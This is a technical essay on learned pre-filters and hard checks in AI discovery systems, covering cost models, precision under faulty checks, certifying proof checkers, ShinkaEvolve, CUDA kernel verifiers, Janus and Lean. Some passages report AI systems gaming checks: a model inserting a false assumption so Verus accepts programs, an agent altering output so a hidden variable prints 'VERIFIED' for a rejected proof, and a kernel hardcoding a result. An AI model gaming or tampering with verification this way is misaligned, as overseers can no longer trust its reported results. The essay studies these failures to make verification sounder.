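Let b be the share of the generator's candidates that are good, r the judge's recall, and f the share of bad candidates that the judge passes. Generating a candidate costs $c_G$, judging it costs $c_J$, and testing it costs $c_V$. For now, assume that V makes no mistakes.

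Without a judge, every candidate costs $c_G + c_V$ and a share b of them are discoveries, so the average cost of a discovery is

$$\frac{c_G + c_V}{b}.$$

With a judge, only a share $p = br + (1-b)f$ of the candidates reach the test. An average candidate then costs $c_G + c_J + p\,c_V$, and a share br of all candidates are good and get through. A discovery costs

$$\frac{c_G + c_J + p\,c_V}{br}.$$

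Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good, and the judge passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The fraction it passes is then p = 0.008 + 0.099 = 0.107, so the system tests about one candidate in nine. Suppose also that generating a candidate and judging it each take one unit of resources. If a test takes 100 units, the judge reduces the resources needed per discovery from 10,100 units to about 1,590, but if a test takes only one unit, the judge increases them from 200 to about 263.

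The table gives the cost per discovery for this judge and for a much stricter one.

| | Test costs 1 | Test costs 10 | Test costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| r = 0.8, f = 0.1 | 263 | 384 | 1,588 |
| r = 0.2, f = 0.01 | 1,006 | 1,060 | 1,595 |

Setting the two formulas against each other and rearranging shows when the judge pays:

$$c_J + (1-r)\,c_G < (1-b)(r-f)\,c_V.$$

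The left side is the effort of judging plus the generating effort wasted when the judge rejects good candidates. The right side is the net saving on tests. In the example, the inequality is 1.2 < 0.693 $c_V$, so the judge saves effort overall once a test takes more than about 1.73 times as much effort as generating a candidate. A judge that passes good and bad candidates at the same rate never saves effort overall, because r − f is then zero.

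The saving also has a limit. As tests become more expensive, the other costs become negligible, and the cost of a discovery falls by a factor that approaches r/p, which is about 7.5 here. This limit drops as the generator improves. On one set of programming problems, a quarter of first attempts by Wilf and colleagues' system passed the Verus verifier, compared with 6.5% for the best earlier system. The same judge could cut the cost of a discovery by a factor of at most 5.5 with the earlier system and 2.9 with theirs.

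Having a language model read candidates before the triple test would therefore waste money, because the test takes a computer almost no time. AlphaEvolve's longest evaluations, however, take around 100 hours of computing per program. A call to a language model costs very little by comparison, so even a mediocre judge could save many times its cost.

The last row of the table shows the risk of choosing a judge by cost alone. When tests are expensive, the cost per discovery is almost the same for both judges, even though the stricter one rejects four out of five good candidates and the other rejects one in five. The formula assumes that the generator can always make more candidates. If the stock is fixed, such as 10,000 compounds in a freezer of which 100 are good, the stricter judge lets through 20 of the good compounds, while the other lets through 80.

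Someone also has to estimate b, r and f. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, estimates similar quantities from a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 labelled attempts per task, and uses them to divide a budget between generating answers and judging them. Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested against it, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. Checking uses relatively little of the budget in these benchmarks, since Iyengar counts running a test as using none of it and a call to a judge as using the same amount as generating an answer.

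The pilot also showed that a judge's error rate varies by task. Some language models that review software fixes are more lenient on easy problems. Forecasts that used one average rate for all tasks were wrong, so error rates measured in a pilot on easy problems could be far from the judge's rates on hard ones.

### When the check passes bad candidates

The acceptance argument holds only if V is sound, and test suites and noisy measurements aren't. Suppose V passes every good candidate but also 5% of the bad ones. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, V passes those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. The *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are good, is 100/595, or about 17%.

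We can now add the judge from the example, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.1. If its mistakes are independent of V's, it passes 80 of the 100 good candidates and about 50 of the 495 bad ones, which raises precision to about 62%. But if whatever caused V to pass those 495 bad candidates also causes the judge to pass them, 80 good candidates and all 495 bad ones get through, and precision falls to about 14%, lower than with no judge.

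The judge has the same r and f in both cases and passes 990 of the 9,900 bad candidates. The cases differ only in which 990 it passes. An engineer who measured the judge's error rates on ordinary bad candidates could not tell from them whether it nearly quadruples precision or lowers it.

The rate that matters is g, the share that the judge passes among the bad candidates that V also passes. If e is V's own rate of wrong passes, the ratio of good to bad among accepted candidates is

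$$\frac{b}{(1-b)\,e} \times \frac{r}{g}.$$

The first factor describes the system without the judge. The judge improves precision only if r/g is greater than 1, which means the judge passes a larger share of the good candidates than of the bad ones that V would wrongly accept.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. When Iyengar looked at eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of them. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that replacing one judge with a majority vote raises the share of good answers that pass from 80% to 95%, and the share of bad answers from 40% to 50%. The pass rate rises by a factor of 1.19 for good answers and 1.25 for bad ones, so precision falls. Iyengar proves that this comparison determines whether voting lowers the highest precision the system can reach. With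 real judges, the factor was larger for bad answers on MATH-500 and for good answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Generating more candidates doesn't help either. If a system draws N candidates and hands in one of those it accepts, picked at random, Iyengar shows that the result is good with probability

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),$$

where s is the share of candidates that the system accepts and a the share that it accepts and that are good. For V alone in the example, a = 0.01 and s = 0.0595. Ten candidates give a success rate of about 8% and a hundred give 17%, where it stays, even with a million.

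Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this limit in practice. They had several language models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with rather thin test suites, and ran the programs that passed on a much more thorough suite. Among these programs, those by weaker models failed the thorough suite more often. For several of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts checked by the thin suite could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. When the researchers subtracted points for each wrong program that passed the thin suite, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

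False passes matter more in discovery systems than in programming benchmarks because good candidates are much rarer. If one candidate in a million is good and V wrongly passes one in a thousand, only about 0.1% of what V passes is good. FunSearch drew about a million programs per result, which was workable only because its check made no such mistakes.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the wrong programs that passed the thin tests were worse written than the correct ones, for every model and on every measure, including naming, comments and line length. A judge that grades style, which V doesn't check, might therefore pass a smaller share of the wrong programs than of the correct ones, which would raise precision. The researchers didn't test such a judge, and it would work only until the generator learned to write wrong programs neatly.

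### Counting the missed discoveries

When the judge rejects a good candidate, the missed discovery doesn't appear in the records the way a wasted test does. The obvious remedy is to test a random sample of the rejected candidates, provided the system has kept them.

In the example this is slow work. The judge rejects 89.3% of all candidates, and the good ones among them are 0.2% of all candidates, so the share of good candidates among the rejects is

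$$\frac{b(1-r)}{1-p} = \frac{0.002}{0.893} \approx 0.0022,$$

or about one in 450. If a test costs 100, finding one missed discovery this way costs around 45,000, against 1,590 for a discovery in the ordinary run of the system.

A small audit that finds no good candidates among the judge's rejects proves very little. If a share q of the rejects are good, the probability of finding none in m tests is $(1-q)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives a q of roughly 3/m, so m tests without a hit show with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3/m. With 300 tests, the bound is 1% of the rejects, or 0.9% of all candidates. The judge correctly passes 0.8% of all candidates, so the audit can't rule out that the judge is rejecting half of the good ones. The judge is in fact rejecting a fifth of them, and an audit of 300 would find none of these about half the time.

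It takes fewer resources to run the search without the judge for a while, then apply the judge to the candidates already tested. Ten thousand tested candidates contain about 100 good ones, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about eight percentage points. The estimate is valid for that stage of the search. Later, the generator works from better examples and writes different programs, and the judge may not identify the good ones.

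Once the judge is in use, the data collected are no longer enough to check it. Khosrowi makes this point about research recommenders. Developers test them on past discoveries, which the recommendations couldn't have influenced. After scientists start following the recommendations, a successful prediction may mean that the system found a good topic or only that it persuaded people to work on that topic, and nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. A pre-filter in a discovery system limits its own data in a similar way, because only the candidates it passes get tested. If engineers retrain it on those results alone, the training data contain no evidence that any of its rejections were wrong, and a blind spot can last for the whole project. Testing a small random sample of rejects throughout the run is an inefficient way to make discoveries, but it supplies the evidence that retraining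 needs.

Even a correct recall figure doesn't show whether a judge misses good candidates at random or always misses the same kind. An 80% recall could mean that every good candidate has an 80% chance of passing. A miss then only causes a delay, because the generator will probably produce something similar later, and that will probably pass. It could also mean that the judge always passes four kinds of good candidate and never passes a fifth, in which case more searching won't yield the fifth kind.

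Iyengar has measured how much these two readings can differ, though for a generator and not a judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark on 27% of attempts, on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model struggled with largely the same ones.

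An audit can't easily separate the two cases, because it might take 450 tests to find one missed discovery and many more to see what the missed ones have in common. Yet people often build these systems to find unusual candidates, the kind a judge trained on past successes has never seen.

### Who checks the checker

Under the acceptance argument, people don't need to trust J at all, as long as they can trust V. The triple test is easy to trust, but some hard checks are enormous programs. Verus, the verifier that Wilf and colleagues use, translates a program and its specification into logical queries and sends them to a solver called z3, rather than checking proofs itself. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no violation is possible, Verus accepts the program.

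Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that a solver's report that no values satisfy a formula is hard to verify. When a solver reports that a formula can be satisfied, it can supply values that anyone can substitute and check. When it reports that no values work, there is no such example to check. Likewise, it is easier to check that FunSearch's 512-point set is a cap set than to check that no larger one exists.

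A *certifying algorithm* deals with this by producing, along with its answer, a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Philipp's small example has two variables, x and y, each true or false, and four requirements:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A solver claims that no choice of x and y satisfies all four requirements. Its certificate has two steps. The first, "x must be true, by 1 and 2", holds because if x were false, requirement 1 would force y to be true, which violates requirement 2. The second, "contradiction, by 3 and 4", holds because x is true, so requirement 3 forces y to be true, which violates requirement 4.

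The certificate lists which requirements to use and in what order, so the checker only has to follow the steps, never search for them. This is true whether the certificate has two steps or fills 4.6 gigabytes, as one of Philipp's did. The solver can therefore be as complicated as necessary. Like a mistake by J, a mistake in the solver may leave a question unanswered, but it can't get a false answer accepted.

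Small checkers have bugs too. Philipp found that a widely used one accepted a "proof" that two requirements, "x or y" and "not x or y", contradict each other, although both hold whenever y is true. Another checker read −010 as −8, because in some programming languages a leading zero marks a number written in base eight. Solvers including z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for problems that have solutions. None of the z3 errors affects the queries Verus sends, but the version of Verus that Philipp used has three known errors of its own, each of which lets it verify a false statement. Users call Verus sound, which describes its design but not every release.

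Pressure to pass will push a generator toward such gaps, or toward easier ones. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, an earlier system for writing verified programs, whose language model learned to insert a line that made Verus assume something false. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the program passed.

Philipp's answer is to prove the checkers correct. AI agents wrote the checkers and the proofs, and no person reviewed the code. Most certificate formats have two checkers, written by separate agents and verified with different proof tools. The project's checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 software packages, three of which were the fast checkers themselves. The other 17 were the project's own examples, so the figure doesn't show how the method would do on other people's code.

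The project then tested its defences by introducing deliberate faults. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software around them had six gaps. In one case, an agent had altered the function that prints the result, so that setting a hidden variable made the program print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had just rejected. The altered program passed all the project's tests. The proof of soundness covered the checker's decision but not the printed result that a person reads. Philipp closed the gaps.

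Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so a reviewer could easily miss an error that another agent had made in a specification, just as J may wrongly accept a candidate that V wrongly accepted. This matters less for the proofs, because different proof tools check them, but only reviewers check the specifications. One solver produced a valid proof about a problem slightly different from the one it had been given, and a verified checker accepted it.

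Philipp's specification for one of the checkers also requires only soundness, meaning that whatever the checker accepts must be true. A checker with a hidden trigger that made it refuse certain valid proofs would still meet this requirement, but whoever controlled the trigger could decide which truths it certified. Similarly, a saboteur who controlled a pre-filter could decide which truths were certified without needing to get a false result accepted.

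## Pre-filters in program search: what has been measured

To work out what a pre-filter saves, you need to know its recall, what share of bad candidates it passes, and how much time or compute each test takes. Papers on program search rarely report the first two. They usually compare how quickly a search improves with and without the judge, which is sometimes enough to estimate the missing figures.

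### Rejecting near-copies

A language model asked to improve a program may return a nearly identical one, and running it wastes a test. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from Sakana AI, similar to AlphaEvolve, that checks for such near-copies before running anything.

The first stage uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. ShinkaEvolve feeds it the part of the program that the generator may change, and compares the resulting list u with the list v of each program on the same island:

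$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Two identical programs have a similarity of 1. A new program runs if its similarity to every program on the island is no higher than about 0.95. Otherwise, a language model reads the code and decides whether the program is meaningfully different. If so, the program runs; if not, the generator has to write another.

Both stages are learned judges, since nobody can explain in ordinary terms why two programs get a similarity score of 0.96 and not 0.94. They judge novelty and ignore quality, so the main risk is that they reject a program whose small change has a large effect. For example, a program that differs from an old one only in using a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1 could look like a copy and still score far better. The language model reviews only the programs that the embedding filter would have rejected, so adding it can only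 let more programs through.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin tested the system on a packing problem that AlphaEvolve had also tackled: place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps so that their radii add up to as much as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 program evaluations, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. (A program that the filter rejects is never evaluated, so the count leaves it out.)

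Some of that speed came from a looser check. The main run allowed errors of up to one millionth, so circles could overlap slightly. Shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth made the solution pass AlphaEvolve's exact check and reduced the sum of the radii only from 2.63598310 to 2.63598284. A run that used the exact check from the start needed more samples and reached 2.63597771.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin ran the search without the filter, with the embedding stage alone, and with both stages. The embedding stage improved the results substantially. The language model added what they call "marginal improvements", so the programs it rescued can't have mattered much. That may not hold for other problems. The best circle-packing program uses a standard optimiser for its fine-tuning, so the exact constants in its code probably matter less than they would elsewhere.

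The filter also does not account for the whole drop from thousands of evaluations to 150. ShinkaEvolve chooses parent programs differently from a simple greedy search and learns during the run which of several language models to use, and each change helped in its own ablation. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods did about as well as elaborate pipelines in several domains, and warns that an apparent improvement can come from outside the pipeline, such as from domain knowledge its users supplied.

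All these ablations used circle packing, where tests take little compute. In another experiment, the same system searched for a better loss function for training language models, and each test meant training a 556-million-parameter model on two billion tokens. That limited the researchers to 30 iterations. A filter that prevents one wasted test saves far more compute there, but they didn't measure its effect on that task.

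### Reading GPU code before running it

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, used judges to look for faults while searching for faster CUDA kernels. A CUDA kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, and the number of GPUs limits how many kernels can be tested at once.

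In each round, language models write eight kernels. Three verifiers, which are language models with tuned prompts, then read each one. The first decides whether the code will compile, the second whether it uses memory correctly, and the third whether it computes the right numbers. The four kernels with the most yes votes run on the GPUs, where a hard check compares their output with the output of standard code for several input sizes and random seeds.

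The compilation verifier was right 82% of the time, the memory verifier 80% and the numerical verifier 73%. This order is plausible, since a missing declaration is visible in the code, while the model may have to work through the calculation to find a numerical error. But the order isn't firmly established, because the researchers tuned each verifier on a balanced set of only 30 kernels, and at that size an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The verifiers did about as well on some 20 kernels not used in the tuning.

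Verifiers with the same accuracy can also differ in recall, the share of good kernels they pass. On a balanced set, a verifier that passes 90% of good kernels and 30% of bad ones is 80% accurate. One that passes 70% of good kernels and 10% of bad ones is also 80% accurate, but it rejects three times as many good kernels.

The whole system's results give a rough estimate of recall. For the forward pass (the ordinary direction of the computation), 55% to 70% of tested kernels were valid without the verifiers and 80% to 85% with them, mostly because fewer kernels failed to compile. If the generator was equally good in both cases, eight proposals contain 4.4 to 5.6 valid kernels on average, and the four that reach the GPUs contain 3.2 to 3.4, so the verifiers let through roughly 60% to 75% of the valid kernels. Even a perfect judge would lose some, because only four kernels are tested and the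 eight proposals contain more than four valid ones on average. The verifiers also don't predict speed, so the fastest kernel of a round may be among the four that never ran.

The verifiers also saved little time, between almost nothing and a fifth. Writing eight kernels takes about a minute and a half, reading them takes as long again, and compiling, checking and timing four of them takes about six minutes. A nine-minute round therefore produces a valid kernel every 2.6 to 2.8 minutes. Writing four kernels and testing them all would produce one every 2.7 to 3.4 minutes. The cost formula predicts a small saving here, because over half the candidates were good anyway and the test took only four times as long as the judging.

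The verifiers also don't screen out kernels that are correct but useless. One task in KernelBench, an existing benchmark, included a softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the softmax always gave 1. A generated kernel that hardcoded the 1 compiled, gave the correct output and ran 124 times faster than the original. When Lange, Sun and colleagues removed tasks with this and similar flaws, the average speedup of their own kernels fell from 3.13x to 1.49x.

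A hard check can guarantee that a bad judge won't let in a bad result only if the check is sound, and sound checks for GPU kernels are hard to find. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) ran a stricter set of fixed tests on 2,638 kernels that another system's check had accepted, and 39.5% had failures that would remain at any numerical tolerance. Most of these kernels returned an ordinary number where the original returned an infinity or "not a number". Whether a user would mind is debatable, and without that test the failure rate falls to 8.7%. These rates may not apply to the check used by Lange, Sun and colleagues, which is tighter than the usual practice of trying a few random inputs of a single size and tolerating errors of about 1%.

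Shah and Shrestha point out that a language model verifier's rate of wrong acceptances depends on the model and the kernel, and must be measured separately. Accuracy on 30 ordinary examples doesn't show how often the verifiers accept bad kernels that also pass the GPU test.

The fixed checks can also come first. *LARK* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to check generated kernels, and rejects some faulty ones before it calls any language model. For instance, it rejects a kernel if a whole group of threads would write to the same memory cell, or if Lean finds a counterexample to the claim that two threads never collide. A programmer can look at the counterexample and either dispute it or fix the kernel.

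### Predicting how well a program will do

It is harder to predict how good a working program is. The problem comes up in machine learning, where testing an idea often means training a model. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that most automated research agents still run every candidate, while a few use a language model to choose which ideas to run in full. In the studies it reviews, language models pick the better of two solutions more often than chance but are still often wrong.

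Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested whether language models can pick the better of two solutions to a data-analysis problem without running them. Given a checked report on the data, the models chose correctly in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. An agent that can run only one program from each pair would therefore find the better one 1.23 times as often as by tossing a coin. Although this advantage is modest, the agent they built around these predictions converged six times faster than agents that run everything, and its results were 6% better.

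Comparing two programs once gives an agent only a small advantage, but it can make many such comparisons before it runs anything, and the advantages add up. The models also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, so an agent can accept their choice when they are confident and run the programs when they are not.

*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained specially to read a complete program and predict what it will print, whether it will crash and what score it will get. This model is a surrogate in the strict sense, and surrogates have a weakness that a test on randomly chosen pairs doesn't reveal.

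### A frozen surrogate

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, demonstrate it with green fluorescent protein, whose brightness researchers have measured for many variants. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search through more distant ones. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted scores of the selected variants rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

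The surrogate may have been quite accurate near its training data, but a search selects the highest predictions, and these are more often mistakes the further the search moves from that data. The highest of a thousand noisy readings is too high for the same reason. Repeating the measurement doesn't help here, though, because a frozen surrogate repeats its error. If a hard check follows the surrogate, these errors only waste the laboratory's budget on dim proteins.

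Retraining the surrogate as results come in is the obvious remedy, but results are few because each test takes a lot of time or compute. They also come from whichever region the search happened to concentrate on.

### How Janus works

Liu and colleagues' system, also called Janus, deals with the shortage of data by having a language model write the surrogates. From a description of the scientific problem, the model writes a short program that predicts a candidate's score using features, equations and conditions that make physical sense. The model leaves some numbers open, such as a coefficient or a threshold, and Janus fits these to the results of real tests. When new results arrive, Janus can refit the numbers without new code.

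A small experiment shows why this helps. The task was to predict how many machines can send data at once before a computer network becomes congested. Based on 12 simulations, a formula written by a language model predicted that point in eight unfamiliar network settings with an average error of half a step on the scale of tested sender numbers, compared with 2.1 steps for the best of five standard statistical models. Networks change suddenly once the load exceeds the capacity. A language model can build this into its formula because its training text describes it, whereas a statistical model has to infer it from 12 data points.

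Janus then has to decide which surrogates to trust. It rates each mainly by whether its top few picks include the best programs tested so far, and gives less weight to how well it ranks the rest. It also allows for surrogates that work well only on some kinds of candidate. It groups the programs in the archive into regions by the similarity of their embeddings, assigns each new candidate to the nearest region, and scores it with the surrogates that have the most credit there. The credit of surrogate e in region r is

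$$F_{e,r} = (1-\alpha)\,F(e) + \alpha\, g_{e,r}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+\kappa},$$

where F(e) is the surrogate's overall rating and n is the number of candidates in the region that it recommended and Janus has since tested. The term $g_{e,r}$ measures how those candidates turned out, and κ is a constant. At first n is zero and only the overall rating counts. Once n reaches κ, the record in the region counts for half.

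Each candidate x now has a predicted quality s, a predicted probability p of being valid at all, and an uncertainty σ, which is large if the surrogates disagree or have often been wrong. Janus discards candidates that look hopeless and ranks the others by

$$w_q\, p\, s + w_u\, p\, \sigma + w_n\, \eta,$$

where η is the distance from the nearest region and the three w's are fixed weights. The first term favours candidates that look good, the second those about which the surrogates know little, and the third those unlike anything in the archive.

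Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A safe candidate with p = 0.9, s = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.1 gets 0.72 + 0.045 + 0.05, or about 0.82. A more unusual one with p = 0.7, s = 0.6, σ = 0.4 and η = 0.6 gets 0.42 + 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.86. Janus tests the unusual one first, although the surrogates predict that it will do worse.

After choosing a candidate, Janus discards the predictions and runs the full test. Only candidates shown to be valid by that test can enter the archive or count as the best so far, so the generator never learns from a program admitted on the basis of a prediction. The surrogates still influence the search because they determine which candidates are tested and therefore what the archive can contain.

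Before ranking, Janus drops any candidate that every surrogate marks as invalid, so the formula can't recover it. At regular intervals, Janus therefore sends a newly written program straight to the full test. This also provides a sample of test results that the judge had no part in selecting, which is needed to audit a pre-filter.

### Five tasks

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a version that evolves candidates the same way but without surrogates. They ran each version three times on five design problems. The table gives the number of full tests each version needed to reach 99% of the final improvement of the version without surrogates.

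| Task | Full test | Without surrogates | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 30 simulated cycles at each of three temperatures | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing a network queue | Six packet-by-packet traffic simulations | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Splitting light by wavelength | Simulation of two wavelengths crossing a patterned material | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Running a chemical reactor | One-hour batch under three sets of conditions | 15 | 3 | 80% |
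| Restocking perishable goods | 36 simulated periods of 180 days | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average saving is 59.1%, and Janus also ended with better results on all five tasks. The two largest savings come from the easiest tasks, where Janus needed three and five tests. There was hardly any data to fit a surrogate to by then, so those savings must come more from the language model's prior knowledge, or from luck, than from the surrogate. The average saving on the other three tasks is 44%.

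All the full tests are fairly quick simulations. Liu and colleagues list full-scale versions of three of the tasks that take between 10 hours and four days. Halving the number of tests would matter most for these versions, but nobody ran Janus on them.

Janus used between 1.8 and 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per full test as the version without surrogates. On the light-splitting task, it used roughly 94,000 extra tokens for each test it saved, assuming the average rates apply to the early part of the run. Using that many extra tokens is worthwhile if a test takes ten hours, but not if it takes a second.

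Two better-known kinds of judge did worse. One was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a candidate's score from the known scores of similar candidates. It measured similarity using embeddings of the code. On four of the five tasks, this was worse than using no surrogate, both over the whole run and at the end. Raising one current limit in a charging program barely changes its embedding but may cause the battery to overheat. Embeddings work well in ShinkaEvolve because it uses them only to check whether two programs look alike.

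The other was a language model that read up to 50 tested programs with their scores and predicted the score of a new one. Over the whole run it did worse than Janus on all five tasks and used eight times as many tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language model had no estimate of uncertainty, no bonus for novelty and no unranked tests. The result therefore shows that Janus as a whole beat a plain language-model judge, but not that a program is a better judge than the model that writes it.

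Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Janus one at a time to find out which ones matter. They did this on two tasks, with 200 full tests for the network queue and 70 for the light splitter. The table gives the final improvement over the starting program.

| Version | Network queue | Light splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Full Janus | 6.0% | 656% |
| No new surrogates during the run | 5.2% | 430% |
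| One surrogate instead of several | 5.1% | 341% |
| Surrogates rated on the whole ranking | 5.8% | 405% |
| No credit for results in a region | 4.9% | 383% |

Every change made the result worse, though the runs varied a lot (the 656% figure has a spread of ±120 points). The second row fits the protein example. With a fixed set of surrogates, the average improvement over the whole light-splitter run was only 5% lower than with full Janus, but the final improvement was 34% lower, because the old surrogates were good enough early in the search but not later. All of these versions keep the unranked tests, so the results don't show how many good candidates those tests recovered.

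Surrogates that evolved during the search were also better at ranking candidates they had not seen. Liu and colleagues used a score that is 1 if a surrogate's top three are the true top three in the right order. On 40 later candidates per run, the score rose from 0.69 with the original surrogate to 0.97 with the evolved one for batteries, from 0.61 to 0.92 for the light splitter, and from 0 to 0.69 for the network queue.

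These results depend on the language model, and a pre-filter written by a weak model can be worse than none for much of a search. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Janus was well ahead on the battery task throughout. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was behind the version without surrogates on average over the run and overtook it only towards the end.

### Judges written out as code

Since Janus's surrogates are programs, people can read them. The surrogate for the battery task started with general measures of charging performance. The evolved version also uses the peak temperature, the voltage headroom, the time spent at high charge and two chemical processes that wear out the battery. An engineer who wonders why Janus passed over a charging plan can rerun the surrogates and may find that they predicted the battery would get too hot. If the engineer knows that the temperature threshold is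 wrong, they can change it in the code.

Readable parts can also be reused. The light-splitter surrogate separately predicts how much of each wavelength reaches each of two outputs, then adds up the four predictions with fixed weights. When Liu and colleagues changed the task so that one wavelength mattered four times as much as the other, they changed only two weights. Without any new data, the surrogate scored 0.96 on the same measure of its top three.

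*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this approach can go in web search. To compare search engines, researchers need to know which of thousands of documents are relevant to a query, and they increasingly use a language model to judge each one. The paper's method, ExecJudges, calls the model only when setting up a query. The model writes three short programs that grade each document by looking for words and phrases, and ExecJudges averages the three grades and rounds down.

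For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one of the programs looks for sentences that mention a founding together with either 1865, when the movement began, or 1878, when it took its present name. Accepting both years is debatable. With an ordinary language-model judge, nobody would have known about this choice, but here it is visible in one line of code, and anyone who disagrees can remove a year.

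The programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on three collections of short passages, but clearly less well on two collections of longer documents. When Sonnet and the model that wrote the programs were both given 16 graded examples per query, the programs did better than Sonnet on the three passage collections and came close to it on the other two. Writing the programs costs 17 to 49 cents per query, which is less than grading with Sonnet costs once there are more than about 200 to 350 documents.

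As pre-filters, though, the programs would have a serious weakness. On two of the three passage collections, the versions written without examples gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that human assessors had given the highest. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program looked for a phrase like "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One relevant passage explains that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold, but it never uses such a phrase, so it got a zero. Sonnet graded it correctly. In a discovery system, the equivalent would be a good candidate that solves the problem in an unfamiliar way. With 16 graded examples, the programs missed less than 9% of the top passages.

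A program of this sort applies a fixed, readable rule, so it counts as a hard check, though not a very good one. When it runs before a compute-heavy test, it does the same job as an early stage of AlphaEvolve's cascade. The code shows that both 1865 and 1878 count, but not why the model chose them or what it missed.

The parts around the program can also be opaque. In Janus, a neural network produces the embeddings that determine which region a candidate belongs to, and so which surrogates score it and how novel it seems. An engineer can read every surrogate and still not know why those five judged a particular candidate. The choice of judge can be opaque too. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs for scoring a controller's behaviour. In each generation, several calls to a language model decide by majority vote which scoring program to keep. An engineer can read the winning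 program but still not know why the model voted for it. Janus is better in this respect because it keeps surrogates based on how well they predict real results.

It is also unclear how much people gain from being able to read a judge. The typical ExecJudges program has about 70 lines, most of them patterns for matching text, and Agichtein and colleagues didn't measure how well people could check one. They tried four ways of correcting the programs from examples of their errors, but none improved the grades on new passages. They also didn't test what happens when somebody writes documents to suit the programs. A generator that gets its examples from an archive could do this without seeing the code, because if only candidates with the right keywords get tested, it will learn to imitate those.

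## Formal proof: judges that steer, a checker that accepts

Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving out of FunSearch because a proof checker's verdict doesn't show whether a search is getting closer to a proof. Systems that search for formal proofs address this by building a proof one step at a time. A learned judge estimates which unfinished proofs are worth continuing, and the checker decides whether a finished proof is correct. The judge is needed mainly because there are too many possible next steps to try them all, whereas the surrogates in program search reduce the number of slow tests.

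### What the kernel checks

Most of this work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Lean treats a proof as an object built from smaller proofs. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", you write a function that swaps the two parts of a pair, and Lean checks that the result is always a proof of B paired with a proof of A. The proof of a deep theorem is an enormous object of this kind, but Lean checks every part of it using a small set of rules like these.

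Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that two programs split the work. A large program called the elaborator translates what a person or a model has written, with all its shortcuts, into a minimal language. A much smaller program called the kernel checks the translation step by step.

The kernel gets a statement and a proof, but no information about their origin. If a sound kernel makes the final decision, the acceptance argument applies, and no learned part of the system can get a false theorem accepted. The proof also doesn't have to resemble one a person would write. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about seL4, a small operating system whose correctness people have proved in Isabelle, another proof checker. The human proof is a single compound command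 that relies on lemmas prepared for the purpose. The paper's system produced a 29-step proof that used none of those lemmas, and Isabelle accepted it.

Kernels can have bugs, but a wrong proof would get through only if its error happened to trigger an unknown bug. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong statement. Programmers have also written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

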